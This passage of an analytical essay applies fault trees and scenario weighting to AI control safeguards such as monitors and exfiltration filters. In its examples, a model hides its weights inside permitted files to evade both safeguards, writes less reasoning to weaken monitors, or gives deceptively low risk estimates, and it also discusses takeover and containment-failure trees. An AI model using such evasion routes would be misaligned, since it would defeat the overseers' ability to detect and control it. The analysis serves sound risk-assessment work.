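Once the break accounts for most of the risk, each extra safeguard only halves the risk, but an analyst who averages first would believe that each one cuts it by a factor of 17. To get the chance of total failure below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need seven such safeguards, while averaging first would suggest that three are enough.

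At an OR gate, averaging first overstates the probability of failure. The probability that at least one of the two safeguards fails is 0.093, but averaging first gives 0.115. This overstatement is fairly small, so in a tree with both kinds of gate it is unlikely to offset the understatement at the AND gates. The two methods are certain to agree only if at most one basic event in the tree depends on the scenario.

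### Breaks as common causes

In safety engineering, a common cause is an event that can disable several components at once. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives floods and earthquakes as examples and explains that backup systems are effective only if their failures are as independent as possible. A break in a model's behaviour is a common cause for every safeguard that depends on that behaviour. For example, two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning would probably weaken together if the next model wrote down less of its reasoning.

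One failure is therefore evidence about the others. If the first safeguard in the example fails, the probability of a break rises from 10% to 85%, and the second safeguard has a 43% chance of failing too. An analyst who assumed independence would still put that chance at 6%.

A different kind of safeguard can therefore also reduce risk much more than another similar one. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind lowers the chance of total failure from 0.025 to 0.0125. Replacing one of the original two with a safeguard that fails 1% of the time, whether or not a break occurs, lowers it to 0.0006. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building might come close to such a safeguard, because it does not rely on recognising what the model is doing.

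Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI models are currently too opaque for strong guarantees. That is a good reason to seek guarantees from equipment outside the model, such as a limit on outgoing data, though this limit would not stop a model from sabotaging research from within.

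A break as large as the one in the example would be easy to detect if tests could trigger it. Suppose testers plant ten misaligned actions in the new model's transcripts and the monitor catches all ten. After a break, the monitor would catch all ten only about once in 1,000 tries, so the probability of a break falls from 10% to about 0.01%. A release decision therefore depends on the weight given to breaks that the developer's tests would not reveal. For example, planted actions cannot show whether the new model could disguise its own misaligned actions better than the testers disguised the planted ones.

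### When the tree itself changes

A new failure mode changes the structure of the tree as well as its probabilities. Suppose the next model might learn to hide its weights inside ordinary files that it has permission to send. The monitor and the filter would work as well as before on everything they inspect, but neither would detect the hidden weights. The analyst has to add a basic event, H, for a successful hidden transfer, which creates a new minimal cut set, {A, H}, that doesn't include the failure of either safeguard.

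The table gives the tree's results under three scenarios. After a break or with a new failure mode, an attempt is more likely to succeed, so the model is also more likely to make one.

| | Continuity | Break | New failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attempt | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M: monitor misses it | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| F: filter fails | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| R: misconfigured route | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
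| H: hidden transfer | Not in the tree | Not in the tree | 0.6 |
| **Probability of the top event** | 0.000011 | 0.025 | 0.060 |
| Weight | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

The weighted total is about 0.0037, or 1 in 270. As in the airliner example, the most likely scenario contributes very little, since continuity has 88% of the weight but only 0.3% of the risk. This changes the developer's priorities, because the misconfigured route accounts for about ten-elevenths of the risk under continuity but less than 1% of the weighted total.

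An analyst who kept the old tree for the new failure mode and changed only the probability of an attempt would get 0.00011 for that scenario instead of 0.060. This error is much larger than any in the earlier examples, and better data on the two existing safeguards could not correct it.

### Fault trees in AI risk analysis

The closest published precedent for this approach is *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the parameters too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

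An AND gate near the top of their tree joins six conditions: superintelligence is possible by this route, somebody builds the initial AI, containment fails, humans fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on those goals. The probability that all six hold is very sensitive to dependence among them. If each condition had an independent probability of 50%, the probability that all six hold would be 1.6%. If there were instead an even chance that all six probabilities were 90% or all six were 10%, each condition would still have a 50% chance on average, but the probability that all six hold would be 27%.

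Takeoff speed acts something like a structural break in this tree. Barrett and Baum place two branches of an OR gate below "containment fails": a hard takeoff, in which the AI improves too quickly for people to intervene, and a soft one that leaves them time. Takeoff speed also affects the part of the tree about goal safety, because one way to make the AI's goals safe is to train it while it improves, which Barrett and Baum say is possible only in a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff is therefore a common cause of failures in containment and in goal safety. An analyst quantifying this tree should treat takeoff speed as a scenario and solve the whole tree for each speed.

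Barrett and Baum proposed weighting different fault-tree structures. They did not know whether an AI would need all four types of safety measure before takeoff or only one, so they used a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested assigning a probability to each version. The choice of gate can matter more than the inputs. If each measure independently failed 20% of the time, the overall chance of failure would be 0.16% if one working measure were enough and 59% if all four were necessary. Weighting the two versions equally gives about 30%. An analyst could use the same method for a new failure mode.

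They also added "other" nodes throughout the tree for possibilities they had not identified. These nodes are a useful reminder that the list is incomplete, but an analyst has nothing specific to measure when estimating their probabilities.

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues applies to current AI systems and comes with a workbook. Assessors use fault trees to work backwards from a harmful outcome to the chains of events that could lead to it, then assign each chain a severity level and a likelihood band. The highest band covers likelihoods from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. These wide bands suit break scenarios, since few people could defend a figure more precise than an order of magnitude.

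The framework classifies discontinuous advances as "known unknowns", which assessors should explore through scenarios and forward-looking threat models. One of its main techniques is to raise one feature of the AI system to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. This could miss the main effect of a break. In the two-safeguard example, raising only the monitor's failure probability to 0.5 gives a 0.5% chance that both safeguards fail, but raising both probabilities to 0.5 gives 25%. More thorough versions of the assessment also consider how pairs of features interact, which would catch this case if the assessor paired the right ones.

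The workbook summarises many scenarios by their highest risk level, because an average could hide a serious scenario among milder ones. For the three-scenario tree, the largest single contribution is 0.0025 and the total is 0.0037, so reporting only the largest loses little. But the maximum does not rise just because there are more scenarios. Ten mutually exclusive scenarios contributing 0.0025 each would total 0.025, while the maximum would still be 0.0025.

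### How current models treat dependence

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent and rarely justify the assumption. They note that an AI model good at writing malware is also likely to be good at evading detection. Most of these risk models are also static, describing one type of attack against one set of defences.

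Modelling every dependence separately quickly becomes impractical. With ten parameters, an analyst would need ten probabilities and 45 pairwise correlations. A single break scenario requires only two values for each parameter and one weight, or 21 numbers in total. This is simpler because it assumes the break is the only reason the parameters move together, which will be roughly right for some safeguards and wrong for others.

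Touzet and colleagues recommend two standard tools for dependence, Bayesian networks and copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it affects. Adding a node for the break, with an arrow to each safeguard, gives the same 0.025 as solving the tree twice. A copula describes how quantities vary together without specifying a cause. In the example, a correlation of about 0.39 between the two failures would also give 0.025, but it would not determine how a third safeguard behaves or how the estimate should change when testers find evidence of a break. The network is therefore the better choice when the analyst knows what the common cause would be.

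Dependence matters just as much in a bowtie diagram, which has a fault tree to the left of a central event, such as losing control of an AI agent, and a tree of consequences to the right. Barriers on the left make the event less likely, and barriers on the right limit the damage. A break that weakens monitoring could weaken both sides, because people who cannot detect what a model is doing will also struggle to stop it. Averaging each side separately across scenarios and then multiplying the results repeats the mistake of averaging two safeguards separately.

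Analysts often express uncertainty in such models with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. If the draws are independent, high values on some paths offset low values on others, and the result looks more certain than it is. Suppose ten mutually exclusive paths could each lead to loss of control with a probability somewhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. Independent draws give an average total of 10%, with a 90% interval from 8.5% to 11.5%. If all ten probabilities depended on the same unknown, such as how well the model can deceive people, the interval would run from 5.5% to 14.5%.

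None of these published works appears to assign a weight to a break and recalculate a fault tree assuming that the break has occurred. The method needs no new mathematics, so the more likely obstacles are choosing the weight and knowing what to assume after a break.

### Whether weights are probabilities

Seismologists use similar weights in logic trees. They disagree about which models of earthquakes and ground shaking to use, so each branch of the tree is an alternative model with a weight. The manual for OpenQuake, a software package for calculating earthquake hazard, describes an intense debate since 2005 over what the branches and weights mean.

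Some analysts treat the weights as probabilities and report the mean over all the branches as the hazard. Others report the spread of results, usually as percentiles. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva support the second approach in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis) and illustrate the dispute with biased coins. One boy has two coins that land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Another has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If somebody randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%.

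The example also shows why the order of averaging matters for safeguards. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.54², or about 29%, if a coin is chosen at random before each toss, but 33% if the same unknown coin is tossed twice. Two safeguards that face the same new model correspond to the second case.

Both interpretations are useful for a break. Before a developer trains the next generation, the weight is the ordinary probability that the break will happen. After training, the break has either happened or not, and the weight describes only what the analyst knows. In either case, the mean of 1 in 270 is the right figure for calculating expected harm, but it does not match the risk in any of the three scenarios. Marzocchi and colleagues warn that testing a forecast against its mean alone can lead people to reject a reliable model. For example, finding that both safeguards fail together 25%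 of the time would contradict the mean of 2.5% but match the break scenario exactly.

Weighting also requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that analysts can meet either requirement in practice. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only for people who read each branch as a claim that its model is true. Some seismologists instead define a weight as the probability that a branch is the one analysts should use. Weights defined this way can follow the rules of probability, but the tree may still omit a possibility that the analyst never thought of.

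Overlapping branches are a minor problem in the three-scenario tree. A break and a new failure mode could occur together, and the analyst can add a fourth scenario for that case. If half of the new failure mode's weight moves to the fourth scenario, and the total weights on a break and on a new failure mode stay at 10% and 2%, the overall probability falls only from 0.0037 to 0.0036.

Missing branches are much more serious. Suppose the analyst reserves 5% of the weight for unlisted scenarios and reduces the other weights in proportion. The overall probability of the top event would then be 0.35% if it never occurred in those scenarios and about 5.4% if it always did. The second figure is too pessimistic to be a best estimate, but it shows how much a small unlisted weight could matter. Jackson and colleagues report a similar concern from their workshop that many current methods may in effect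 give lower bounds on risk because they cover only some scenarios.

A single branch can also be too narrow. Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, says that the branches and weights together must represent an underlying continuous distribution. In the safeguard example, the failure probability of 0.5 after a break represents a range of possible values. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely, and both safeguards shared the same value, the average would still be 0.5, but the chance that both fail would rise from 0.025 to 0.033. For three safeguards, the chance that all fail would double from 0.0125 to 0.025. An analyst can approximate this range with several break branches, such as mild, moderate and severe.

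### Eliciting the weights

The evidence on past jumps is compatible with a break probability of either 1% or 30% per generation (see the section on averaging), so the weight has to come largely from expert judgment. Similarly, in seismology, *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA* (Runge and Scherbaum, 2012) describes selecting and evaluating models as a major challenge in regions with few earthquakes.

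Experts need a definition of a break that testers could later check. "A discontinuity in alignment" is too vague. The analyst could instead ask how likely the current monitor is to miss more than 10% of the next model's misaligned actions. For the final estimate, the analyst should ask about breaks that the planned tests would not reveal. Some of those will be discovered only through incidents or better tests, so the analyst should also ask about breaks that ordinary tests would catch, which allow a quicker check on the experts' judgment.

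The analyst should ask experts separately for the probability of a break and for each safeguard's failure rate with and without one. An expert who is asked only how likely the monitor is to fail may average over both scenarios and answer "about 6%". That answer is reasonable, but nobody can recover the 1%, the 50% and the 10% weight from it, so using it can give the wrong result at every AND gate.

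Different questions may also need different experts. Paté-Cornell recommends using experts mainly for the parts of an analysis where they have real experience. A network engineer could judge how a filter would perform against a much more capable model, but might know little about how likely training is to produce such a model.

When experts disagree, the analyst should solve the tree for each of them before averaging. Suppose one expert thinks that each safeguard would fail 10% of the time after a break and another thinks 90%. Averaging their estimates first gives 50%, and the earlier total of 0.025. Solving the tree for each expert and then averaging gives 0.041, because a pessimist who is right about one safeguard is probably right about the other. This problem does not arise when experts disagree only about the weight, since the result is proportional to the weight apart from the small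 contribution under continuity.

Touzet and colleagues describe the Delphi method, an established way to reduce disagreement. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method but do not require agreement, and take the highest estimate that remains after discussion. Using the highest estimate is sensible for deciding which risks need a closer look, but it is less suitable for comparing the costs and benefits of a safeguard, because taking the highest answer to every question can greatly exaggerate the total.

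Some analysts use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising but warn of circularity, because the tools that produce the estimates have the same architecture as the systems under assessment. That concern is especially strong for a break weight, because a model with hidden misaligned goals would have a reason to give a low number.

### The weight at which a decision changes

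As with the earlier forecasts for generation 7, a decision-maker may not need an exact weight. Let c be the probability of the top event under continuity, b its probability after a break, and T the highest probability the developer will accept. The weighted probability reaches T when the weight on the break is

w = (T − c)/(b − c)

Suppose the developer will accept a 1% chance that an attempt gets past all the safeguards. The table gives the threshold for three designs.

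| Safeguards | All fail under continuity | All fail after a break | Break weight at which the risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 4% |
| Three similar | 0.000001 | 0.125 | 8% |
| Two, one of them unaffected by the break | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Never |

Someone who puts the probability of a break at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would disagree about whether either of the first two designs is acceptable. Both would accept the third, so the developer could check that a break would leave the second safeguard unaffected instead of arguing about the probability. If that claim were wrong, the third design would be no better than one with two similar safeguards.

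Averaging first would raise the threshold for two similar safeguards from 4% to 18%. A developer who believed the break weight was 10% would then release the model even though its own standard required another safeguard.

With three scenarios, the threshold depends on two weights. In the weight-copying tree, the top event is 2.4 times as likely under the new failure mode as after a break, so each percentage point of weight on the new failure mode adds about as much risk as 2.4 points on a break. If the developer's limit were 0.5% a year, the risk would exceed it at a weight of about 20% on a break and zero on a new failure mode, or about 8% on a new failure mode and zero on a break. As with averaged forecasts, the analyst should publish each scenario's result alongside the total.
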